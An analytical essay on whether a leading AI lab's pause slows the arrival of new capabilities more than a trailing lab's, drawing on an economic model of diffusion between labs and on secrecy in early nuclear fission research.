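# Whether restraint by the leading AI lab matters more than restraint by a trailing lab

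## The question and how the argument runs

An AI lab exercises restraint when it chooses to delay or limit the training, internal use or release of a model. The usual reason is to gain time. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) bases the case for a pause on AI capabilities advancing faster than regulation, governance and alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend). A pause by one lab gains time only if other labs do not take its place, and how soon they could do so may depend on whether the pausing lab is ahead of them or behind.

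The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any lab has reached, including in unreleased models. The leader is the lab whose best model is at the frontier at a given time, and a trailing lab, or follower, is one whose best model is behind it. Which lab leads can depend on the measure, since one lab may have the strongest model for writing software while another has the strongest for mathematics. The arrival date of a capability is the date when any lab first reaches it, even if only a few employees have seen the model.

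One view is that if the leading lab held back, labs a few months behind would take its place, so its restraint would change which lab arrives first but hardly change the date. The other is that followers move as fast as they do partly because the leader has shown them what is possible, so a leader that holds back slows them too. In their simplest forms, both views imply that a trailing lab's restraint has no effect on the arrival date, but they differ on how much the leader's restraint matters.

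### Restraint on training, on internal use and on release

Only restraint on training can delay the capability's arrival, because the capability doesn't exist until someone trains a model that has it. Restraint on training also withholds proof of feasibility, which is evidence that a capability can be achieved. Rivals may get this evidence without learning the method. But a lab that explains its pause by warning that a dangerous capability is close still gives its rivals part of the evidence.

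A pause in training can delay a lab's progress by less than the length of the pause. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would postpone the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research continued in the meantime, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected it to make up some of the lost time, though by no means all. Growth in computing power can also shorten the delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs whose computing power doubles every six months. A lab that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to capability research from 50 to 25 percent reaches the end point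 of Gan's model after about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the lab does the later work with more chips. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the delay should be measured by how much later the lab reaches that point.

A lab that trains a model and then limits how its own staff may use it has already reached the capability. Its restraint delays the next capability, because labs now use their models to build the successors. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If even half of that gain is real, a limit on internal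 use slows the leader considerably. Other labs can still learn that the capability is feasible unless the leader also keeps quiet about what it has built.

The same condition applies to restraint on release, and labs have not always met it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In both cases, rivals learned that the feat was possible. Holding back a release after such an announcement does not change the arrival date, though it still denies rivals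 a product to examine and outputs for distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.

### The replacement view

Suppose that every lab works alone and learns nothing from the others. Each lab then has its own date for a given capability, and the arrival date is the earliest of them. For two labs, A and B:

arrival date = the earlier of A's date and B's date

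If A is ahead and delays, it postpones the arrival date by the length of its delay or by its lead over B, whichever is smaller. Once B overtakes A, further delay by A has no effect on the date. If B delays, the arrival date doesn't change. So the leader's restraint matters more than a trailing lab's even in this case, but it matters little when the labs are close together.

By most accounts the labs are close. Amodei said in November 2026 that one American AI company is rarely more than a few months ahead of the next, and that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If those gaps are the right numbers to put into the formula, one American lab stopping for good would delay the arrival date by a few months at most, and all the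 American labs stopping together would delay it by a year at most.

Anthropic wrote in its June essay that a pause by one lab is achievable immediately but "would change who the front-runner is", without creating the wider deliberation that the company wanted. It also warned that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. Felstead, relying on the essay, concluded that a single lab's pause would accomplish little. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that each company can slow its own pace but not the others', so a lab that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. These statements carry some weight, since Anthropic knows its competitors well. But Anthropic gives no estimate of how long the next lab would need to take the lead without Anthropic's example, and others repeating its claim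 adds no evidence.

A second argument, often made alongside this one, is that restraint hurts a lab or country that holds back when its rivals don't. In a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down on its own. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all held back but each loses by holding back alone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the same argument about countries when he said that the United States could not pause because China would not. But the harm to whoever pauses doesn't determine how long a dangerous capability is delayed, since a pause could ruin a lab and still delay the capability by a year, or do the lab little harm and delay nothing.

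Gan offers a formal model related to the replacement view. In his main model, each lab advances on its own computing power and keeps its findings private, and all three labs start level, so if one slows down, the other two still arrive on time unless they choose a different speed. With three labs, a small step back by one leads the others to slow down if the commercial prize for winning is worth more than three times the value that each lab has regardless of who wins, and to speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times that value, so rivals ignore a small step back, but they respond to a large one by partly matching it. He concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, measured by the probability of catastrophe rather than the arrival date. The main model cannot settle whether followers depend on the leader,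 because its labs learn nothing from one another.

### Adding what followers learn

The replacement view takes B's date as given. If B learns from A, then B's date moves when A's does.

Diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leader to followers, runs through publications, products, employees who change jobs, copying and theft. News of success alone may help. A research director who knows that an approach has worked somewhere can commit money and people to it with less fear of wasting them, and can tell the staff to keep going after the first failures. Two quantities describe B's position. B's independent date is the date at which it would reach the capability if no one had shown it first. Its imitation lag is the time it needs to reach the capability after another lab has shown it. B arrives by whichever route is quicker:

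B's date = the earlier of B's independent date and (A's date + the imitation lag)

In a hypothetical example, Lab A reaches a capability at month 12. Lab B can copy it in 5 months but would not reach it until month 24 on its own. B therefore reaches it at month 17, and an outside observer sees two labs 5 months apart.

If A delays by 9 months, to month 21, B still arrives at month 17 on the replacement view, so the arrival date moves by 5 months. On the learning view, B has nothing to copy at month 12. It would take until month 24 working alone or month 26 copying A, so it arrives at month 24. A is still first, at month 21, and the arrival date moves by the full 9 months. If A stops for good, B arrives at month 17 on the replacement view, a delay of 5 months, and at month 24 on the learning view, a delay of 12 months. If only B delays by 9 months, A still arrives at month 12.

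| Case | Arrival date, replacement view | Arrival date, learning view |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | month 12 | month 12 |
| A delays 9 months | month 17 (5 later) | month 21 (9 later) |
| A stops for good | month 17 (5 later) | month 24 (12 later) |
| B delays 9 months | month 12 (no change) | month 12 (no change) |

The replacement view and the learning view differ only on how long B would have taken by itself. B cannot copy A before A has arrived, so copying never makes B the first lab. The arrival date on the learning view is therefore the earlier of A's date and B's independent date, which is the replacement formula with month 24 instead of month 17.

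The two views also differ on what happens to A's lead. On the replacement view, a 9-month delay leaves A 4 months behind B, which is the change of front-runner that Anthropic described. On the learning view, A stays first through any delay shorter than 12 months, but its lead shrinks, from 5 months to 3 in the example. Anthropic's June essay warned that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. That worry still applies on the learning view, because a delay can narrow the lead even as it pushes back the arrival date. A reader who cares mostly about which lab arrives first may therefore judge the delay differently from one who cares about the date.

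A could instead train the model on time, at month 12, but withhold it from the public until month 21. If A announces the result at once, B can start copying immediately and may arrive around month 17, or somewhat later if it needs to study the product itself. If A says nothing and nothing leaks, B arrives at month 24. Either way, the capability first arrives at month 12, when A finishes training. Secrecy about a finished model affects how soon a second lab gets the capability, which matters a great deal for something like the ability to break into computer systems.

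With more than two labs, the leader's restraint can delay arrival only until the earliest date at which a follower would get there independently. If A stops permanently now and a third lab, C, would need until month 19 by itself, the arrival date moves back by 7 months instead of 12, however dependent B may be. Replaceability, the degree to which other labs would do the work that a restrained lab leaves undone, therefore depends on the most self-sufficient follower, which may not be the lab in second place. C may be hard to identify from outside because, if it can copy as quickly as B, both arrive at month 17.

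The zero in the last row of the table depends on the simplifying assumption that A learns nothing from B. Gan also works out the opposite extreme, in which every lab immediately publishes all its findings. All labs then share a single frontier, and each lab's research brings everyone's date forward, so restraint by any lab would delay that date. Real labs publish some findings and withhold others, so a trailing lab's restraint may delay the leader's date somewhat.

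### Why the observed gap understates the leader's effect

People who argue about pauses usually start from the visible gap between the labs, which is 5 months in the example, although the true limit on A's effect is 12 months. The visible gap is the shorter of two periods, the imitation lag and the time from A's date to B's independent date. The second period is the limit on A's effect, so the visible gap can understate that limit but never overstate it. The gap equals the limit only when B's own work would have produced the capability at least as soon as copying did. Otherwise, the gap mainly measures how fast B copies, and a fast copier looks like a close competitor even if it could not have developed the capability alone.

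Amodei's figures, a few months between American labs and six to twelve between American and Chinese models, are gaps between labs that have watched one another throughout. They already reflect whatever the followers gained from the leader's papers, products and announcements, so they are lower bounds on how long the followers would take to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a continuous model, in which a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than its raw lead. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now.

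The lower bound holds only if A's restraint does not change B's independent effort. If B saw a chance to finish first, it might raise more money or hire A's researchers, which would bring its independent date forward. Gan's result on prizes allows rivals to either speed up or slow down, so theory does not determine the direction of the effect.

Once A has succeeded and the news is out, no one can observe when B would have succeeded unaided. If A holds back and B succeeds alone, observers learn B's unaided date but not when A would have succeeded. Historians and analysts therefore always have to estimate one of the two dates from indirect evidence, such as what a follower was working on before the news, whether it changed course afterwards, and how long labs took when the leader kept its success secret.

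A lab's rank therefore affects whether it can excuse itself by pointing to its rivals. The employees who signed the petition work at companies in different positions, yet they gave the same reason for all of them. A lab in third place is nearly correct that its own pause would not change the arrival date, but the same claim may be badly wrong for the leader, and the leader cannot find out by measuring its lead.

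### What has to be true for the leader to matter more

The arithmetic is simple and sound, but the learning view also depends on three premises about real labs, so it may still describe them incorrectly.

The first premise is that followers need the leader's proof that a capability is possible. If B already believes the capability is within reach, has a programme under way and can buy the same chips, it may get there on its own only a little later than it would have by copying A, or even sooner. Then the two views give nearly the same answer. This is a serious possibility, because researchers in one field read the same papers and often try the same ideas in the same year. A follower that turned to a line of work only after the leader's success would be evidence for the premise, while one whose own project was already well advanced when it heard the news would be evidence against it.

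Restraint must also keep the proof from other labs. A pause in training does this only while the lab's smaller experiments stay private and its staff do not take the idea elsewhere. A hold on release does this only if the lab stays silent. But a lab that wants credit for its caution, or wants to warn governments, has a reason to describe what it is holding back, and a more persuasive warning gives other labs better proof.

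The last premise is that one lab stays in the lead and knows it. If the lead changes often, a lab that trails today may be ahead when the next capability comes within reach, and its restraint would then count as a leader's. Unreleased models make it hard even for the labs to tell who is ahead. According to Axios, the model behind OpenAI's mathematical proof was more powerful than Astra, the company's flagship, and outsiders learned of it only because OpenAI chose to tell them. A leading lab may therefore think it is second and keep training because it believes a pause would change nothing.

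## A model of what happens when the leader halts

The example of Labs A and B does not explain why B would need until month 24 to reach the capability alone. Explaining that requires separating the part of B's speed that comes from its own research from the part that comes from A. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the two. Gan wrote it to study agreements between two countries to pause AI development, which required working out how long one country could stand still before the other passed it. With some care, the same algebra can describe two companies.

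### Raw lead and catch-up time

Test scores and release dates allow a fair estimate of the raw lead, because they show when the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader halted, and nobody can observe it while the leader keeps advancing. In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) draws a similar distinction and puts the Chinese model Kimi K3 about five months behind the American frontier, but does not expect Chinese labs to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until nine to eleven months after its announcement. That forecast extends trends from a period when the American labs were advancing, so it does not show how long catching up would take if they halted.

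In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research at a speed a, in points of capability per month. It also learns from the leader, and this diffusion closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month:

follower's speed = a + δG

If δ is 10 percent, a follower 50 points behind gains 5 points a month from diffusion, and one 10 points behind gains 1. It is reasonable to assume that these gains shrink as the gap narrows, because a lab close behind has fewer of the leader's results left to absorb. But δ covers every channel of diffusion, from distillation and theft to the encouragement of knowing that something works. Gan has no separate term for that encouragement, so his model cannot isolate its effect.

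Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. If G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt, then after t months the gap is

G = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the progress the follower was getting from the leader divided by the progress it was getting from its own research, both at the moment of the halt. If u is 1, the follower was getting half of its progress from the leader. If u is 4, it was getting 80 percent.

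Gan then supposes that the follower had been keeping pace, so that before the halt both sides moved at the speed a + δG₀. The raw lead in months is the gap divided by that speed, G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression in u alone:

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If a follower learns nothing, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so the follower needs exactly the raw lead to catch up, which is the replacement view. The ratio rises without limit as u grows, reaching about 1.4 when u is 1 and about 2 when u is 4.

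The follower takes more months to catch up than it was behind because it had been moving fast with the leader's help, and that help runs out as the gap closes. The figures below are calculated from Gan's formula for a follower 6 months behind with u equal to 4. The leader's speed before the halt is set to 1, and the gap is in months of progress at that speed.

| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
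|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. Near the end, it has almost nothing left to copy and advances through its own research, at a fifth of its earlier speed.

### Where the 81 percent comes from

Gan took his main targets from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The post estimated that America's raw lead over China was about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Given both numbers, one can solve the ratio formula for u and then calculate the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, which is u / (1 + u).

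| Raw lead | Catch-up time | Ratio | u | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

These figures assume constant speeds. Gan's full version begins at a future milestone, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. As in Gan's model of competing labs, getting from the first milestone to the second takes 18 months at full speed, and computing power doubles every 6 months. Better models also make research faster. When the model is fitted to a follower that is 6 months behind and would catch a halted leader in 12 months, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

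The 81 percent is weak evidence that followers depend on the leader. The AI Futures Project expected a long catch-up because, in its view, much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It offered no calculation and described the proposals in the post as the product of "the better part of a week". Gan converted its estimate of a year back into a share for diffusion, so his figure is the group's opinion expressed as a percentage. He acknowledges this, calling the targets judgments and the share "model-implied rather than directly measured".

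The share also changes a lot with small changes in the estimated catch-up time, and an expert who says "about a year" could easily have meant nine months. With a 6-month raw lead, lowering the catch-up time from 12 months to 9 cuts the share from 80 percent to 58, and lowering it to 8 months cuts the share to about 45 percent.

The weakness of the fitted follower is another reason for doubt. Working alone, it does research at 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace, so 13 percent of the leader's pace corresponds to 1.7 percent of its computing power. A country or company with far more computing power than that would fit the calibration only if it used that power very badly when working alone.

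Gan also models followers that rely less on diffusion and more on their own research, keeping the 6-month lag. A follower that gets 61 percent of its initial progress from diffusion catches up in 9.1 months. One that gets 41 percent takes 7.6 months, and one that gets none takes 6.0 months, equal to the lag. A follower with no diffusion but as much research capacity as the leader takes only 4.4 months, because computing power has grown since the leader made the same progress. This follower was already gaining on the leader before the halt.

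The visible gap is therefore the minimum catch-up time only when the gap is not already closing. This matters for rivals with similar budgets, because a lab that is behind today but has recently built more data centres than the leader may catch up in less time than the visible gap.

Growth in computing power also shortens the time a follower needs to catch up when both labs pause. In Gan's calibration, a follower that secretly resumes research at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the halted leader. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The capability gap is the same in all three cases, but a follower that resumes later starts with more chips. A lead therefore can't be expressed as a fixed number of months, even when both labs have stopped research.

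### A leader that slows without stopping

A leader can also keep working at a reduced speed, which Gan writes as ν. The gap then grows by ν each month and shrinks by the follower's progress, so it changes at the rate ν − a − δG. It settles where these balance:

resting gap = (ν − a) / δ

If ν is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end point first. If ν is at least a, the follower never overtakes. So a leader can slow to the speed of the follower's own research and stay ahead, though its lead keeps shrinking. That speed is a fifth of the leader's earlier speed when u is 4, and half when u is 1.

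In the full calibration, the leader normally spends half of its computing power on capability research and could cut this to about 0.85 percent without losing first place. It would then finish in month 47 instead of month 18, just as the follower caught up. On the replacement view, a leader six months ahead could not delay the finish by more than six months. The longer delay in the model comes almost entirely from the follower's weak research, which is the least certain part of the calibration. The leader also has little margin for error. If it spends 0.5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety research, it loses first place after about 20 months.

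The formula for the resting gap also implies, though Gan does not draw this out, that a leader's old lead grows back after a temporary pause if it returns to its original speed, a + δG₀, because its resting gap at that speed is exactly G₀. In the example with a 6-month lead and u equal to 4, a six-month halt cuts the lead to 1.9 months. After the restart, half of the missing lead returns in about five months. In this model, Anthropic's worry that a slowdown would let less cautious developers catch up applies to a limited period, although a great deal could happen in that time.

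In a more extreme case from Gan's calibration, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes the leader after about a year but has to work alone from then on, so the leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The pause delays arrival by almost 22 months, more than three times the raw lead.

But this result requires the leader to keep adding computing power for three years without training anything new, so that it restarts with 64 times as much as it had when it stopped. Gan treats the growth of computing power as given but acknowledges that a pause could change the incentive to invest. A government might keep building data centres through a long pause, but a company that depends on outside investors would find that much harder.

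A later arrival is also not necessarily safer. Gan's scenario starts with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe from full-speed development on the leader's side alone. Adding a racing follower raises the global probability to 80 percent. If the first arrival ends the danger everywhere, a 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers that to 29 percent. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also finishes, the same pause lowers the probability only from 99 percent to 94. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what the leader can do about the follower after the leader arrives, which the model doesn't explain.

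### Applying the formula to two close labs

The one-year estimate applies to a halt by the whole American industry. If only one American company halted, the other American companies would continue, and Chinese labs would keep learning from them. For a single company, the follower that matters is the lab just behind it, which may be in the same city and buy the same chips.

Gan does not apply his formula to such a pair, but with a raw lead of 3 months, it gives a catch-up time of about 4.2 months if u is 1 and about 6 months if u is 4. After the leader halts, the trailing lab therefore needs one to three months more than the raw lead to catch up, which looks like a small correction to the replacement view.

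The halt has its larger effect after the follower reaches the level where the leader stopped. The follower is then the new leader and has no one ahead to learn from, so the frontier advances at speed a. That is half the follower's earlier speed when u is 1 and a fifth when u is 4.

Suppose that the old leader would have reached the next capability X months after the date on which it halted for good. The follower needs T* months to reach the old leader's level and then (1 + u) × X months to cover the remaining distance alone. The capability therefore arrives later by

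delay = T* + uX

The table assumes a raw lead of 3 months and a capability that was 6 months away. As before, the figures are calculated from the constant-speed formula, and Gan does not report them.

| u | Catch-up time | New arrival date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 3.0 months | month 9 | 3 months |
| 1 | 4.2 months | month 16 | 10 months |
| 4 | 6.0 months | month 36 | 30 months |

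The delay in the last row is ten times the delay on the replacement view, even though outsiders would have seen the same 3-month gap before the halt in every row. A permanent halt is the extreme case. If the leader instead resumes before the follower catches up, it is still ahead, and at constant speeds the capability arrives later by the length of the pause.

These delays are probably too long. The constant-speed formula leaves out the growth of computing power, which would speed up the new leader's work. It also includes only two labs. If a third were level with the new leader, each would make discoveries the other had missed, and both could move faster than either would alone. Gan's diffusion term cannot represent this because it depends only on how far a lab trails one that is ahead overall.

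There is also reason to doubt that u is as high as 4 for two rich American labs. In Gan's full model, a follower 6 months behind can keep pace without any diffusion if it has half of the leader's computing power and uses it equally well. With a 3-month lag, it needs about 70 percent. Without diffusion, a follower with u equal to 1 does as well as if it had a quarter of the computing power it needs to keep pace, and one with u equal to 4 does as well as if it had a twenty-fifth.

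That is possible for a lab with plenty of chips only if, without the leader's example, it would spend most of them on approaches that fail. Research involves many failures, so a value near 1 is believable. A value of 4 would mean that one of the best-funded research organisations in the world gets four fifths of its progress from a competitor. But nobody has measured u for any pair of labs, and the delay depends on u more than on anything else in the formula.

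### How a halt could change the follower

In Gan's model, the follower's own research continues on the same path whether or not the leader halts. A real halt would probably speed up that research, since customers, money and researchers could move to the follower. Unlike Gan's model, the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two firms that respond to each other throughout.

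Its size matters a lot. To move the frontier at the old leader's speed, the follower would have to multiply its own research speed by 1 + u, which means doubling it when u is 1. If it did, it would close a 3-month gap in about 2.4 months and continue at full speed, so the leader's permanent halt would delay the next capability by less than the raw lead. The replacement view would then be correct, and would even slightly overstate the effect of the leader's halt.

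Doubling research speed is hard, however. In Gan's model, the follower would need four times as much computing power for capability research, or 25 times as much if u were 4. It could not quickly get that much by winning one competitor's customers. Researchers who left the old leader could help more, because they would also bring its methods, which would raise δ as well as a.

For smaller changes, Gan works out how each source of progress affects the catch-up time. With a raw lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, a 10 percent increase in either the follower's own research or the rate of diffusion shortens the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. If the follower gained a modest number of customers or staff, it would therefore catch up weeks sooner.

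The leader has some control over this. A company that pauses training but keeps selling its existing models gives customers less reason to leave, and it can use the income to keep its researchers. It can also slow diffusion by guarding its research and limiting what rivals can copy from its models. In Gan's full calibration, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The leader can act on diffusion by itself, but it can't control how many chips its rival buys.

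### The follower's effect on the leader

Like the example of Labs A and B, Gan's model makes the simplifying assumption that the leader learns nothing from the follower, so the follower does not appear in the equation for the leader's speed. The equations therefore imply that a trailing lab's restraint leaves the arrival date unchanged, but the paper does not support that claim, because the result follows from the assumption.

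The assumption is hardest to defend for the 36-month pause. When the old leader restarts, it is behind the country that passed it, so by Gan's own account of diffusion it should now learn from that country. In the model, however, it regains first place entirely through its own research.

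## Nuclear research, 1939 to 1949

It is easier to study how a follower depends on a leader in the race to build an atomic bomb, because letters, laboratory reports and government decrees show what several followers knew and when they learned it. These documents also record how physicists tried to keep proof of feasibility from their rivals.

In January 1939, news spread among physicists that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Physicists next had to find out whether fission released these secondary neutrons, and how many.

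### Szilard's request and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. His main competitor was Frédéric Joliot, later Joliot-Curie, who led a laboratory in Paris. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot, warning of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He said that physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if they decided to.

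The letter had little effect. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Joliot's team took it for a private initiative, and that two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. In mid-March the Paris team announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had just found the same thing independently and had asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

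No one had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival American group in Washington agreed to support the plan.

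Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would comply. If others published first, his team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press report had persuaded the team that the Americans had already published the main result. In a letter to Szilard on 19 April, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle but wrote that it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory capable of doing the work.

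Three days later *Nature* published his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, but the French estimate convinced many physicists that one was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began planning experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the war office. Weart concludes that the paper led to official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union as well.

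The timing supports him for Britain and Germany, but it doesn't show how much later those programmes would have started without the paper. An American news service had already written in February about an explosive chain reaction. *Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* describes how Nikolaus Riehl, a physicist at a company that traded in uranium, also approached the German army. According to Weart, by February 1940 researchers in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out, without publishing it, that a reactor would run if they could find the right material to slow the neutrons. These independent discoveries suggest that silence in April 1939 would have caused a delay of months rather than years.

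But even a few months' delay might have been useful. War began in September 1939, and scientists in France, Germany and Britain then stopped publishing on fission anyway. If Joliot had agreed to wait until the autumn, German physicists would have had to measure the number of neutrons themselves. Weart notes that in early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were attempting such measurements.

The Columbia group could not have kept the secret alone, because the Paris group was about as advanced and would have published regardless of what Columbia did. This is roughly what the replacement view predicts for labs at similar stages.

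### The graphite measurements

Szilard told Joliot in July 1939 that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still withhold later results as "a second line of defense". One such result concerned the moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons unless the uranium is enriched, and enrichment was extremely expensive. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, works well but was scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons.

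In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, also asked him to. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon. In February, the American Institute of Physics (1940) had agreed to hold the manuscript until he released it. By the summer, a committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing American fission papers before journals printed them.

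The system did not stop every sensitive paper. In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that described the first step towards making plutonium, a second bomb material. Neither man had seen the work's connection to fission. Withholding papers could also arouse suspicion. In April Szilard had written to Joliot that Germany was reportedly blocking publications on uranium and working on it in secret, and he gave this as a reason to reconsider publishing.

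The American physicists kept working while they withheld their findings, so their silence could delay a rival's reactor but hardly their own.

German researchers had no access to Fermi's value and made their own measurements. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reconstructs these measurements from wartime reports. Physicists express absorption in millibarns, and a lower figure is better. Werner Heisenberg had predicted about 3 millibarns for pure carbon, and his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a chain reaction could not work above 7.8. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured 9.2 in graphite made by Siemens, the purest that Germany produced in quantity. They attributed most of this absorption to the carbon itself and concluded that graphite was unsuitable.

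Three months later Wilhelm Hanle found about seven parts per million of boron in the Siemens graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that even this trace explained much of the result. The German army's review of February 1942 noted the impurity but concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. The physicists then concentrated on heavy water, which by Höcker's calculation gave ten times as much neutron multiplication as carbon for the same mass of uranium. Weart writes that they never obtained enough heavy water.

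Park and colleagues also recalculated the wartime measurements, because both sides had underestimated how strongly carbon scatters neutrons.

| Material | Absorption measured in wartime (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX graphite, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
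| Speer graphite, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT graphite, United States | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because the Germans had wrongly ruled out carbon. After the war, Heisenberg also blamed Bothe's experiment. Park and colleagues reject this account. They argue that Bothe was right that German graphite was impractical, and that Germany lacked the raw material for anything better. Graphite makers need coke, a residue of heated coal or oil, and the purest kind comes from petroleum. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

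The Americans were also far from certain about graphite. Fermi's 1940 value was 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern figure, but Park and colleagues think this was largely because of experimental error. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. In early 1941 Szilard thought that heavy water and beryllium, another alternative, looked more promising. The turning point came the following winter, when two physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania and learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from a nearby refiner. In May 1942 a test pile using graphite made from this coke came within half a percent of a self-sustaining reaction. The government then took over the production capacity of National Carbon, the largest manufacturer, and Fermi's reactor ran on 2 December.

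Park and colleagues have the better case on Germany. If Fermi's value of 3.0 had been published, it would have agreed with Heisenberg's prediction and given Bothe reason to think his sample was impure, but Hanle soon reached that conclusion anyway. Knowing that the Americans were optimistic might have encouraged the Germans to look for purer carbon, but they would still have lacked good coke. The secrecy may have mattered more elsewhere. Weart notes that the Soviet, French and British programmes also neglected carbon at first, and Germany's shortage of good coke doesn't show what those programmes would have done with Fermi's value.

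### The Soviet programme before and after Hiroshima

Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could build a fission weapon in the foreseeable future. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, that changed after June 1941, when intelligence sources reported that Britain and the United States were making massive efforts to build one. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the renewal of Soviet nuclear research, which the German invasion had halted, to September 1942. Stalin authorised it to find out whether a bomb was feasible. At this point he had evidence that rivals believed a bomb could be built, which is weaker than evidence that one worked.

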